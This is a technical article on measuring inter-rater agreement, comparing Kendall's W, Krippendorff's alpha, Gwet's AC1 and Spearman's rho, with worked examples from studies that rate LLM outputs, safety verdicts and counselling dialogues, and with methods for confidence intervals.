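So W is the average of $k^2$ correlations, $k$ of which are raters' perfect correlations with themselves. These raise W most when the panel is small. Legendre (2005) points out in *Species Associations*, a paper on using W in ecology, that two judges with a rho of zero have a W of 0.5.

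| Raters | Average W if they share no order | Mean rho if W is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

W can fall below the values in the middle column only if raters tend to rank items in opposite orders. A W of 0.60 is therefore weak evidence of agreement with two raters and fairly good evidence with ten. Readers can adjust for the number of raters by computing the mean rho, $(kW-1)/(k-1)$. If there are ties, this conversion is approximate, and it requires that the software applied the usual tie correction.

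The conversion makes a large difference in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026). Five political science students compared pairs of short replies to pro-Russian claims and chose which was more persuasive, which was more emotionally engaging and which was more likely to be shared. No two students saw the same pair, so the researchers estimated a separate ranking of the replies from each student's choices. They then computed W on the 89 to 95 replies per claim that all five students had seen.

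W was 0.376 for persuasiveness, 0.374 for emotional engagement and 0.237 for shareability. The paper treats 0 as the value for no agreement, but with five raters the expected W is 0.2 when there is no agreement. The mean rhos are about 0.22 for both persuasiveness and emotional engagement and 0.05 for shareability, so the students barely agreed on which replies people would share.

Kronfeld and colleagues compared W with the values they got from shuffled rankings, which accounts for the floor, and eight of nine results were significant. This is evidence that the students shared some order, but a mean rho of 0.22 is still not strong. They also argue that the true agreement is higher, because each student saw a reply only two or three times and the estimated rankings are noisy. This is plausible, but the data don't show how much higher. A few dozen pairs judged by all five students would have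 answered the question directly.

W can also be significant when one rater disagrees with the rest. Legendre treats four mite species as judges and ranks ten sites by each species' abundance. W is 0.44 and significant, but one species has a mean rho of −0.17 with the other three. He suggests shuffling one judge's ranks at a time to test whether that judge belongs with the others. He also found that the standard chi-squared test for W is too conservative with few judges and that a shuffling test works better. For a panel of three to five, reading the pairwise rhos is easier and also shows whether one rater disagrees with the rest.

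### How well the defence of the low alphas holds up

Wang and colleagues' values of W still correspond to fairly high rhos when converted for five raters, so the floor is not a serious problem for their results.

| Quality | Alpha | Normalised alpha | W | Mean rho from W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Informativeness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Soundness | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
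| Readability | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The normalised alpha is meant to remove differences in how raters use the scale. Normalising raised three of the alphas by 0.11 to 0.17, so these differences contributed to the low values. They were probably not the main reason, though, because the highest normalised alpha is still only 0.37 and most of the disagreement about individual explanations remains.

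W can be much higher than alpha because alpha measures agreement on individual ratings, while W measures agreement on how raters rank the methods. If each rater's ranking comes from averages over the 30 claims, as it probably does, much of the scatter in individual ratings cancels out. Suppose two raters' scores for single explanations have a correlation of only 0.12, which comes entirely from a shared view of which methods are better. Their averages over 30 claims would then have a correlation of about 0.80, because $30 \times 0.12 / (1 + 29 \times 0.12) \approx 0.80$. Alpha can therefore be low and W high even if all raters use the scale in the same way.

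Ratings that are nearly useless individually can still produce a stable ranking after averaging, which helps with the study's purpose of comparing methods. But the ranking doesn't help determine whether a particular explanation is misleading or what a score of 4 for soundness means.

A high W is also weaker evidence that raters agree about close competitors than that they agree about the ranking as a whole. The methods included an "Oracle" that received the correct answer, and an older system, CofCED, that strings together sentences from news reports. CofCED had the lowest human ratings for soundness and readability. If five raters ranked seven methods and all agreed on the best and worst, but ordered the other five at random, the mean rho would average 0.64 and W would average 0.71. That W is higher than three of the four W values in the study.

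So the W values don't show that raters agreed on whether G-Defense was better than L-Defense, its predecessor. To show that, Wang and colleagues could report how many of the five raters gave G-Defense the higher average. G-Defense's explanations included a graph as well as text, so raters could probably tell which method they were rating. If all five liked graphs, they would agree on the ranking for a reason that might have little to do with the explanations' quality.

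Wang and colleagues have better evidence that the explanations are useful. The five people judged whether claims were true under three conditions: with no explanation, with one from L-Defense and with one from G-Defense. They made fewer mistakes when they had an explanation. The claims have known answers, so this result doesn't depend on how people use a 1 to 5 scale. People did only slightly better with G-Defense's explanations than with L-Defense's.

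### What each combination of values allows

Researchers can compare alpha and rho only if both describe the same pairs of raters. *SocialPersona* reports alpha for its human raters but rho for human averages against an LLM judge. *CLARA* (2026), a dashboard that scores group discussions, reports human alphas of 0.525 for communication and 0.731 for conflict, and rhos of 0.760 and 0.765 between the human average and the LLM. The gap between alpha and rho for communication is not evidence that raters agree on order much better than on scores, because the rhos involve the LLM and a human average, which is steadier than any one person's scores. *CLARA* also reports alpha between people and the LLM, which is the figure to compare with rho.

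**If alpha and rho are both high**, raters can divide the remaining items, and researchers can use pass marks and averages. Stemler recommends that raters still overlap on about 30% of the items, so that researchers can notice if a rater's standards drift. With 100 essays, for example, one rater would score the first 35 alone, another would score the last 35, and both would score the 30 in between.

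**If rho is high and alpha is low**, it is reasonable to rely on comparisons when the same people rated everything, but not on pass rates or absolute scores. Sayyad and colleagues found this combination in ratings of how well a voice agent adapts its speaking rate. Their automatic judge agreed with people on the ranking of recordings about as well as people agreed with one another, but its scores were often more than a point away from the human average. They decided the judge wasn't fit to use on its own.

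A researcher can check whether differences in strictness explain the gap between alpha and rho by subtracting each rater's mean from their scores and computing alpha again, using the interval version because the adjusted scores are no longer whole numbers. If alpha stays well below rho, raters may differ in how widely they spread their scores, and Stemler warns that adjusting the means won't correct that.

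The reverse, a high alpha with a low rho, hardly ever occurs for the same two raters, because raters who don't share an order can't have a high alpha. But two raters can give close scores on most items and still have only a modest correlation. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), two people rated 300 generated texts from 1 to 5. Their scores were within one point on 82.7% of the texts, compared with 52% expected from random scoring, but rho was only 0.518. These ratings could support a comparison between systems with many texts each, but not a decision about a single text.

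**If alpha and rho are both low**, scores for individual items aren't reliable in either sense. Averages may still separate systems, as they did for the explanations of news claims, but the researcher has to show this with each rater's ranking of the systems. Low values can also occur when the items are too alike. For speech clarity, Sayyad and colleagues found an alpha of −0.15, even though the automatic judge was within a point of the human average on 90.9% of the recordings.

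## Ratings that are binary or fall mostly in one category

Safety ratings often have the same problem as the speech-clarity ratings of the voice agent. Most outputs are fine, so there are few differences between outputs for the raters to agree on. The ratings are also usually binary, either safe or unsafe. Two raters can match on 96% of the outputs and still have an alpha of 0.32. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether such a low alpha is a fault in the statistic or a valid warning about the data.

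### Two categories leave nothing for the ordinal version to do

With only "safe" and "unsafe", the ordinal distance between the two is always half the total number of verdicts, $n/2$. There is just one kind of disagreement, so the same squared distance appears in the observed and the expected disagreement and cancels:

$$\alpha = 1-(n-1)\frac{o_{su}\,(n/2)^2}{n_s n_u\,(n/2)^2} = 1-(n-1)\frac{o_{su}}{n_s n_u}$$

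Here $n_s$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, and $o_{su}$ is the off-diagonal entry of the coincidence matrix. The right-hand side is nominal alpha. Ordinal alpha also equals nominal alpha on a 1 to 5 scale if the panel used only 4s and 5s.

Rho simplifies too. Each rater's outputs have only two average ranks, one for everything marked safe and one for everything marked unsafe. Replacing those ranks with 0 and 1 is a linear rescaling, which doesn't change a Pearson correlation. The result is the phi coefficient, the usual correlation for a two-by-two table:

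$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

where $a$ outputs are safe to both raters, $d$ are unsafe to both, and $b$ and $c$ are the two kinds of split. Tau-b also equals phi on binary ratings.

### 96% agreement and an alpha of 0.32

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 outputs.

| | B: safe | B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 95 | 2 |
| **A: unsafe** | 2 | 1 |

Two raters each label the same 100 outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Both choose "safe" for 95 outputs and "unsafe" for 1, and each rater alone chooses "unsafe" for 2 others, so they agree on 96 outputs. Of their 200 verdicts, 194 are "safe" and 6 are "unsafe", so alpha is $1 - 199 \times 4/(194 \times 6)$, or 0.32. Phi is $(95 \times 1 - 2 \times 2)/(97 \times 3)$, or 0.31.

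Alpha and phi are close here because each rater flags three outputs. If A had flagged all four of the outputs they disagreed on, A would have flagged five outputs and B only one. Alpha would still be 0.32, but phi would be 0.44. Differences in leniency between raters can therefore make the two statistics differ on binary ratings, as they do on longer scales.

Agreement within each category is more informative than either. It is the diagonal entry of the coincidence matrix divided by its row total, which is how often one rater gives a verdict when the other does. It is 2/6, or 0.33, for "unsafe" and 190/194, or 0.98, for "safe". Each rater flags 3% of outputs as unsafe, but they flag mostly different outputs. The unsafe rate would be 1% if both raters had to flag an output and 5% if one flag were enough.

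With two categories, alpha equals the chance-corrected agreement on either category. After removing one "unsafe" verdict from the pool, 5 of the remaining 199 verdicts, or 2.5%, are "unsafe". Correcting the raw agreement of 0.333 on "unsafe" for this gives $(0.333-0.025)/(1-0.025)$, which is 0.32 again. Starting from the "safe" verdicts gives the same answer. When a category is rare, little agreement on it is expected by chance, so alpha is nearly equal to the raw agreement on that category.

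### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Kilem Gwet, a statistical consultant, thinks the problem is how alpha and kappa estimate chance agreement. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives the example of two raters who look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118 people, and they disagree on the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, but Scott's pi, which is almost the same as nominal alpha, is −0.03.

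Gwet argues that an agreement is due to chance only if at least one rater was guessing, and that raters guess on only some items. The chance term should then be the probability that at least one rater guesses, multiplied by the probability that the raters agree when that happens. Gwet sets the second probability at one half, assuming that a guess is equally likely to be either category.

Nobody can observe the first probability, so Gwet approximates it from how evenly the raters use the categories. If $p$ is the share of verdicts in one category, the variance of a verdict is $p(1-p)$, and its largest possible value is 1/4. The ratio of the two is the estimate of how much guessing goes on:

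$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\times\frac{p(1-p)}{1/4} = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{AC1}=\frac{P_a-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_a$ is the observed agreement. In the safety example, $P_e$ is $2 \times 0.97 \times 0.03$, or 0.058, and AC1 is 0.96. Kappa's chance term for the same table is 0.942, which is one minus Gwet's.

AC2 extends this to ordered scores by giving partial credit for near misses. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, gives its chance term for $q$ categories as

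$$P_e=\frac{T_w}{q(q-1)}\sum_{k}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of scores in category $k$ and $T_w$ is the sum of the credits over all pairs of categories, including exact matches. If only exact matches earn credit, $T_w$ is $q$ and the formula gives AC1, whose chance term can never exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out. AC2's credits depend on the scale and not on the sample. Gwet counts this as an advantage over Krippendorff's ordinal distances, which change with the panel's scores.

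### Paradox or fair warning

*Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) notes that complaints about alpha and kappa have grown since 2013. Gwet and other critics call it a paradox when raters agree often but the coefficient is low. A calculation based on Gwet's 2008 model shows why. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of safe outputs and 95% of unsafe outputs correctly, and make errors independently.

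| Outputs that are really unsafe | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "unsafe" | "Unsafe" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 68% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 28% |

Kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.25 even though the raters are equally skilled in every row, and alpha would fall similarly. A kappa of 0.25 therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless, which is the critics' best point.

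When unsafe outputs make up 2% of the total, 72% of the "unsafe" verdicts are false alarms (last column). The raters are no less accurate than before, but their "unsafe" verdicts are less likely to be correct as unsafe outputs become rarer. Kappa also falls, while AC1 rises slightly.

Krippendorff defends alpha on these grounds with an example that Gwet (2013) quotes in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*. Two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease, and each finds one case, but not the same one. They agree on 998 people, but alpha is about −0.0005. Krippendorff calls the test "totally unreliable" and thinks nobody should trust a doctor who treats patients based on it.

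Gwet replies that this changes the subject from how much the doctors agree to how well the test works, which needs a different study and statistic. Gwet also points out that if the disease were so common that each doctor found only one healthy person, again not the same one, alpha would be just as low, even though the doctors agreed that the other 998 people had the disease.

The reversed example is a weak rebuttal, because the data still contain no sign that the doctors can tell a healthy person from a sick one. It does show that the importance of the disagreement about two people depends on the purpose. The disagreement hardly matters for treating the 998 patients, but it is the only evidence available for deciding whom to spare the treatment.

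Krippendorff also argues, in *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011), that when ratings vary little, they carry little information about reliability. He proposes measures of that information, similar to the power of a statistical test. The safety example supports his argument, because if one rater changed one verdict, alpha could fall from 0.32 to −0.02 or rise to 0.56, while AC1 would stay between 0.95 and 0.97.

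Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, reply that the paradox persists even in data that pass Krippendorff's test of adequate information. They defend AC1 by arguing that raters guess more on harder tasks, so a chance term should rise with difficulty, as AC1's does.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) provide experimental evidence for this in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. They had over 300 people judge the lengths of bars online, then resampled the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 double-rated items that varied in number of categories, difficulty and skew. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could estimate how many matches were lucky. They subtracted these from the observed agreement to get the true reliability.

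| | All sessions | Sessions with a 99 to 1 split |
|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Percent agreement | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Alpha | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Percent agreement predicted true reliability best across sessions, followed by AC1. Even when the answers were evenly split, alpha was 0.37 against a true reliability of 0.55, so skew can't explain why it was too low. From the easiest task to the hardest, actual chance agreement rose from 2% to 38%, but alpha's estimate of it fell from 63% to 51%.

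This is good evidence that alpha is a poor estimate of how often raters guess, but weaker evidence about safety ratings. Zhao and colleagues defined true reliability over all the items together, so a statistic that follows overall agreement was bound to do well. They also assembled the skewed sessions afterwards, so no rater had to spot one unusual item among 99 similar ones. Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, also prefer AC2, along with the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, because they change less when the items are unevenly spread across categories. That stability is an advantage only if the thing being measured stays the same, and the usefulness of an "unsafe" label changes with the distribution of items.

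AC1 also has a serious weakness on rare categories. If each rater flags three of the 100 outputs at random, they will match on about 94% of the outputs. AC1 will average 0.94, compared with 0.96 for the raters in the example, while alpha will average about zero. Gwet's model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a guessing rater says "unsafe" half the time, whereas a bored rater in a safety study is more likely to keep clicking "safe".

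So the two camps are mostly answering different questions, and the numbers from the safety example support different claims.

| Number | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Agreement, 96% | These raters rarely give different verdicts on this mix of outputs |
| AC1, 0.96 | The raters seldom guessed, if guesses are split evenly between the categories |
| Agreement on "safe", 0.98 | If one rater passes an output, the other almost always does too |
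| Agreement on "unsafe", 0.33 | The other rater supports one "unsafe" verdict in three |
| Alpha, 0.32 | There is little evidence that the raters can reliably pick out unsafe outputs |
| Phi, 0.31 | The same, but without a penalty if one rater flags more than the other |

### Counselling dialogues with 11 unsafe verdicts

*Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) compares counselling sessions written by a language model with sessions from three earlier datasets. The comparison used 100 sets of four dialogues, one from each dataset, matched by the client's problem. Each set went to two of four clinicians, who ranked its dialogues on specificity, counsellor competence, authenticity and conversational flow. For safety, they picked out any dialogue in which the counsellor used harmful, dismissive or judgemental language.

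Ordinal alpha for the four rankings ranged from 0.65 to 0.74. Mandal and colleagues judged unsafe sessions too rare for alpha to be reliable, so for safety they reported instead that the clinicians agreed on 91% of sessions.

The published unsafe rates for the four datasets were 3.0%, 1.0%, 1.0% and 0.5%. These rates must count each clinician's verdict separately, with 200 verdicts per dataset, because 0.5% of 100 dialogues would be half a dialogue. The clinicians therefore gave six, two, two and one "unsafe" verdicts, or 11 in all. If the 91% means that both clinicians picked the same dialogues in 91 of the 100 sets, the other nine sets account for at least nine of the 11 verdicts, so the clinicians agreed on at most one unsafe dialogue out of 400. In that case, agreement on "unsafe" was at most 0.18, and alpha was between −0.01 and 0.17.

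Leaving out an alpha based on 11 verdicts was defensible, but the 91% doesn't show that the clinicians almost never agreed about which dialogue was unsafe. The data support the claim that clinicians rarely saw harmful language in any of the datasets, but not that Graph2Counsel was the safest, since it had one unsafe verdict and two of its competitors had two each.

The rankings can't be skewed, because every set has one dialogue in each place, but one dataset, MAGneT, was nearly always last, with an average rank between 3.97 and 3.99 on all four qualities. If the clinicians had always put it last and ordered the other three at random, alpha would have been about 0.60. The reported alphas imply a correlation of only about 0.13 to 0.34 between the clinicians' orderings of the other three dialogues. Alpha was fairly high for the rankings mainly because the clinicians agreed on which dataset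 was worst, while it was low for safety because the ratings hardly differed.

### Scores that bunch at 4 and 5

Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder*, compared a human analysis of interviews with 24 patients to analyses of the same interviews by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Four experts scored each analysis as a whole from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as credibility and conceptual coherence. Alpha was 0.84 for Gemini's analysis, 0.81 for Claude's and 0.69 for GPT-4o's, but only 0.55 for the human one. Moskalewicz and colleagues attribute this to experts varying between 4 and 5, and add that about 86% of scores were within one point of each other.

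Bunching lowers alpha, because a one-point gap counts as full disagreement when a panel uses only 4s and 5s. But bunching can't be the whole explanation, because the scores for Gemini's analysis also ranged from 3 to 5 and had the highest alpha of the four. Two of the experts had co-authored the human analysis and knew which one it was, while the other two didn't know where any analysis came from. If the co-authors scored their own work more generously or more harshly than the other two did, alpha would fall for that analysis in particular. Each expert's mean score would show whether this happened.

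The 86% figure is weak support for the human scores, which all lie between 3 and 5. Moskalewicz and colleagues also report a mean of 4.56 and a median of 4 for the human analysis. These can't both be right, because if half the scores are 4 or less and the rest are at most 5, the mean can't be above 4.5. A one-line count of the 3s, 4s and 5s would have settled this.

These alphas also use criteria as items, so they measure whether the experts agree that an analysis is, for example, more credible than useful. They don't measure whether the experts agree that one analysis is better than another, for which each expert's ranking of the four analyses would be more useful.

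The Bloomberg researchers switched to AC2 for relevance ratings like these, but a high AC2 doesn't show that raters can tell adjacent scores apart. Suppose two raters toss a coin for every output to decide whether to give it a 4 or a 5. With credits based on squared differences on a five-point scale, AC2 will be about 0.94, while alpha and rho will be about zero. The high AC2 correctly reflects that both raters scored everything as good, but reporting that every score was a 4 or a 5 conveys this more clearly, without suggesting that the raters can tell a 4 from a 5.

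### Rating more of the rare cases

The best remedy is to show raters more of the rare category. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a random sample of 100 contains one on average, and about 37% of such samples contain none, which no choice of coefficient can fix. Researchers can oversample by using prompts that tend to elicit unsafe answers, or by running an automatic filter and having people rate much of what it flags. They should also include a random sample of what the filter doesn't flag, so that raters can see cases it misses.

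The extra cases should include borderline ones, because blatant examples are easy to agree on and can inflate alpha, as the deliberately damaged recordings inflated rho in the study of voice agents. Oversampling also raises alpha and kappa even when the raters don't change, so a paper should state the mix of cases it used to calculate alpha. Estimates of the unsafe rate have to come from a random sample or use weights that undo the oversampling.

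Agreement per category is worth reporting whenever a category is rare, preferably as counts. "The second rater confirmed two of six unsafe verdicts" is better than 0.33 because readers can see how little evidence there is. The calculation works for any number of raters and for longer scales. In the six-output table used to compute alpha, for example, agreement was 0.40 for scores of 3 and 0.33 for scores of 4.

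Researchers should also print the distribution of scores for each rater. For two raters and a binary judgement, readers can compute every statistic in the safety example from the four numbers in the two-by-two table, so the choice between alpha and AC1 matters much less if the paper includes that table. James notes that recent language-processing studies with very uneven categories report AC1 alongside kappa, which is reasonable as long as readers don't interpret both on the same verbal scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that labels devised for kappa, such as "substantial", don't carry over to AC1.

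If both raters mark all 100 outputs safe, AC1 is 1.00, but alpha is undefined because the observed and expected disagreement are both zero. The researchers can report that neither rater found a problem, but they have to include some unsafe outputs to learn whether the raters would notice one.

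## What two to ten raters can show

Having a panel rate more outputs, or more of the rare ones, doesn't show how other people would have rated them. Most intervals reported with alpha or rho account only for uncertainty from the choice of items, so a study can report a narrow interval even when its result depends heavily on who did the rating.

### More raters steady alpha but don't raise it

Alpha's observed disagreement is an average over pairs of scores for the same item. Adding raters adds pairs but doesn't bring the scores in any pair closer together, so on average alpha stays about the same. Hayes and Krippendorff stress this because many people believe that reliability is harder to achieve with more observers.

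A larger panel makes alpha depend less on any one person. Each rater takes part in two thirds of the pairs in a panel of three, 40% in a panel of five and 20% in a panel of ten. For the six outputs that raters A, B and C scored, the full panel's ordinal alpha is 0.75, about the average of the three pairs. With the same outputs and instructions, a researcher who had recruited only A and B would have reported 0.83, one with only B and C 0.77, and one with only A and C 0.65.

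Every study with at least three raters should recompute alpha with each rater left out in turn. With three raters, this gives alpha for each of the three pairs. Larger panels make it easier to see whether one rater differs from the rest. Krippendorff's 12-item example has four observers and a nominal alpha of 0.74.

| Observer left out | Nominal alpha |
|---|---|
| First | 0.71 |
| Second | 0.70 |
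| Third | 0.87 |
| Fourth | 0.68 |

The observers disagreed on only three items, and on two of those the third observer was the only one who differed. That is a reason to ask the third observer about those two items but not to drop their scores, because they may have misread the instructions or noticed something the others missed. Hughes's R package has a function that calculates how much alpha changes when any given rater or item is left out.

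Researchers should check the conclusion the same way they check alpha. If system X beats system Y with all three raters but loses when one is left out, readers need to know that, whatever the alpha is.

The range from leaving out raters is not a confidence interval, and a fourth rater could easily have pulled alpha below 0.65. Resampling the raters doesn't give a proper interval for agreement in a small panel either. If you draw three raters from three with replacement, 21 of the 27 possible draws include somebody at least twice. A rater always agrees perfectly with their own copy, so alpha comes out too high. Pandita and colleagues could resample raters because they had more than a hundred and were comparing models, not measuring agreement.

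### Bootstrap intervals for alpha

A bootstrap estimates how much a statistic varies from sample to sample by resampling the data with replacement. For alpha, the difficulty is choosing what to resample.

In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five observers rating 40 newspaper articles could have produced 400 pairs of ratings, ten per article, but missing ratings left 239. Their software draws 239 pairs at random with replacement from these, computes alpha, and repeats this 10,000 times. Alpha for the original data is 0.76, and the middle 95% of the results run from 0.71 to 0.81.

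Krippendorff (2006) describes the algorithm in more detail in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff’s Alpha for coding predefined units*. The algorithm recalculates the observed disagreement for each new sample but keeps the expected disagreement at its original value, which he considers generally more stable. He also states that alpha measures the reliability of the data, not of the observers.

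Drawing pairs of scores overstates how much evidence there is. Five scores for one article make ten pairs, but those pairs all reuse the same five scores. In simulations for his package, Hughes found that the 95% confidence intervals from this procedure were far too narrow and contained the true alpha only 74% of the time.

The alternative is to draw whole items, keeping each item's scores together. Hughes recommended this in the package paper, again with the expected disagreement fixed, and thought it performed well. He changed his mind about fixing the expected disagreement in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022). Alpha is one minus a ratio, and he points out that the numerator and denominator both vary from sample to sample, so fixing one makes the interval too narrow.

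The six outputs are an extreme case of this. Each received two equal scores and a third that was one point away, so every bootstrap sample of them has the same observed disagreement, at least in the interval version of alpha, which uses squared differences. If the expected disagreement is also held fixed, every sample gives an alpha of 0.75 and the 95% interval has zero width, even though six outputs are too few to estimate alpha that precisely.

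### What Hughes's simulations found

Hughes (2022) simulated panels with 64 scores each, from 16 items and four raters, eight items and eight raters, or four items and 16 raters. Bootstrapping the items with the expected disagreement held fixed worked well when the true alpha was low, but the intervals' coverage fell rapidly as alpha rose. Recalculating the expected disagreement for each bootstrap sample helped a lot, although the intervals were still too narrow. With few items, a bootstrap sample contains so many duplicates that it varies less than the original data. Drawing six times with replacement from six outputs gives only about four different outputs on average.

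His own method is a jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time instead of drawing at random, and its intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time in all three arrangements. It starts from the ratio of two mean squares, $\theta = \text{MSA}/\text{MSE}$. MSA is $k$ times the variance of the items' average scores, and MSE is the average variance of the scores within an item. For the six outputs these are 3.66 and 0.33, so $\theta$ is 10.97. Alpha follows from

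$$\alpha = \frac{\theta - 1}{\theta + k - 1}$$

which gives 0.77 with three raters. This is slightly higher than the usual estimate of 0.75, which Hughes shows is biased downward in small samples.

The next step is to recompute the logarithm of $\theta$ without each item in turn. Writing $\eta$ for the logarithm from all $a$ items and $\eta_{-i}$ for the one without item $i$, each item gets a "pseudovalue":

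$$a\,\eta - (a-1)\,\eta_{-i}$$

The squared standard error of $\eta$ is the variance of the pseudovalues divided by $a$. The interval for $\eta$ uses the t distribution with $a-1$ degrees of freedom, and applying the formula for alpha to its two endpoints gives the interval for alpha.

Removing output 1, the weakest of the six, lowers $\theta$ from 10.97 to 5.7, while removing output 3 instead raises it to 13.7. The interval for alpha is correspondingly wide.

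| Method, applied to interval alpha for the six outputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Draw pairs of ratings, expected disagreement fixed | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| Draw whole outputs, expected disagreement fixed | 0.75 to 0.75 |
| Hughes's jackknife | 0.23 to 0.95 |

Only the last of these seems to fairly describe what six outputs can show. On Krippendorff's 12 items, the jackknife also gave 0.23 to 0.95, while drawing whole items with the expected disagreement fixed gave 0.46 to 1.00.

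The choice of method matters much less in large studies. Hughes also analysed a year of daily readings from seven air-quality monitors, and both methods gave an interval of 0.84 to 0.88 after rounding. The number of items may explain why another simulation study, *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, found that the standard bootstrap gave valid intervals for Krippendorff's alpha. Hughes's simulations had at most 16 items.

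In Hughes's results, the downward bias in the usual estimate of alpha comes mostly from having too few items. The maximum bias rose from nearly 10% with four raters to about 15% with eight and about 30% with 16, but Hughes kept the number of scores at 64, so designs with more raters had fewer items. With 30 items and a true alpha of 0.50, going from two raters to ten lowers the expected estimate by less than 0.01.

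The jackknife is the best of these methods for a small study, but there is less evidence for it on 1 to 5 ratings than on continuous scores. Hughes measured coverage with continuous scores. He argues that alpha doesn't estimate any precisely defined quantity when the data are categorical, so there is no true value for an interval to contain. For three-category data, he could check only whether the estimates behaved similarly, and they broadly did.

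### Why these intervals don't cover the choice of raters

If A and B had scored 6,000 outputs instead of six, in the same proportions, their ordinal alpha would be about 0.82, and any of the methods above would put a very narrow interval around it. A and C, scoring the same 6,000 outputs, would get an equally narrow interval around 0.62. Each interval would be correct for its own pair but would exclude the other pair's alpha.

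Resampling items can't do better than this, because each new sample contains the same people with the same habits. Hughes's simulations can't reveal the problem either, because his model gives each score its own independent error, so no simulated rater is consistently strict. The 95% coverage applies to panels whose members differ only by chance, whereas A, B and C differ systematically.

### Intervals for rho

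The usual interval for a correlation transforms it so that its sampling distribution is close to normal, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and transforms the ends back. The transformation, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, is $z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$. For Spearman's rho, Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed an improved standard error. With $n$ items it is

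$$\text{SE}(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}}$$

With 30 items and a rho of 0.5, $z$ is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.204. The interval for $z$ is 0.149 to 0.949, which converts to a rho between 0.15 and 0.74, so the two rankings could share almost no order or agree strongly.

| Items | Interval if rho is 0.5 | Interval if rho is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.15 to 0.74 | 0.58 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.33 to 0.64 | 0.70 to 0.87 |
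| 170 | 0.37 to 0.61 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.76 to 0.83 |

The number of outputs in the third row is the median for the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed. *SocialPersona* had 30 responses, so it belongs in the first row. Its rho between GPT-5.5 and the human averages was 0.58 for coverage (interval 0.25 to 0.79) and 0.76 for fluency (0.51 to 0.89). The intervals overlap too much to tell whether the model was really better at judging fluency than coverage.

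Ties make these formulas less reliable. Ruscio (2008), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman's Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*, confirmed by simulation that their intervals contain the true value less often with ordinal data than with continuous data, and that bootstrap intervals usually did as well or better. A bootstrap is also the easiest way to get an interval for the mean of several pairwise rhos. The researcher resamples whole items, recomputes all the rhos on each sample and averages them, which accounts for the raters that pairs have in common. The resulting interval applies only to the raters in the study.

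### 500 items and five raters

*SHOE* (Noack, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrow interval for rho. The paper presents a metric for image-recognition systems that describe what people are doing with objects. Older metrics count "touch a giraffe" as wrong if the reference answer is "pet a giraffe", whereas SHOE gives partial credit. Five annotators rated the similarity of 500 pairs of descriptions from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 4 (interchangeable) to test whether the credit matched human judgement.

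Rho between the metric's scores and the human ratings was 0.799, with a 95% interval of 0.765 to 0.829. The improved standard error would widen this only slightly, to between 0.76 and 0.83. Noack and colleagues reasonably conclude that 500 items are enough to estimate the correlation well. They also describe the interval as the range to expect if the study were repeated many times, which is true only if the same five people rated the items each time.

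The annotators' disagreement suggests that other people might have given a different result. Rho between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.53 to 0.72, and alpha was 0.57. (The paper calls this ordinal alpha, but the distance formula it prints is the interval one.) One annotator gave the most 0s, and another gave the most 4s. Computing the metric's rho separately for each annotator, or for each group of four, would have shown whether 0.799 depended on any one annotator.

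Noack and colleagues did consider whether five annotators were enough. They estimated that scores for the same item had a standard deviation of about 0.76, which gives the average of five scores a standard error of $0.76/\sqrt5$, or 0.34. This calculation addresses the choice of raters, and more studies should include it. But 0.34 is not as small as the paper suggests. If different people had rated each pair of descriptions, two averages would have to differ by about 0.94 before the gap was clearly more than noise, on a scale that spans only four points. The required gap is somewhat smaller here because the same five people rated everything, so differences in their strictness cancel out.

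### How averaging helps

Extra raters help most when a study uses the panel's average score for each item. If a score is the item's quality plus an independent error, the reliability of one rater's scores is the share of the variance that comes from quality:

$$r_1 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$
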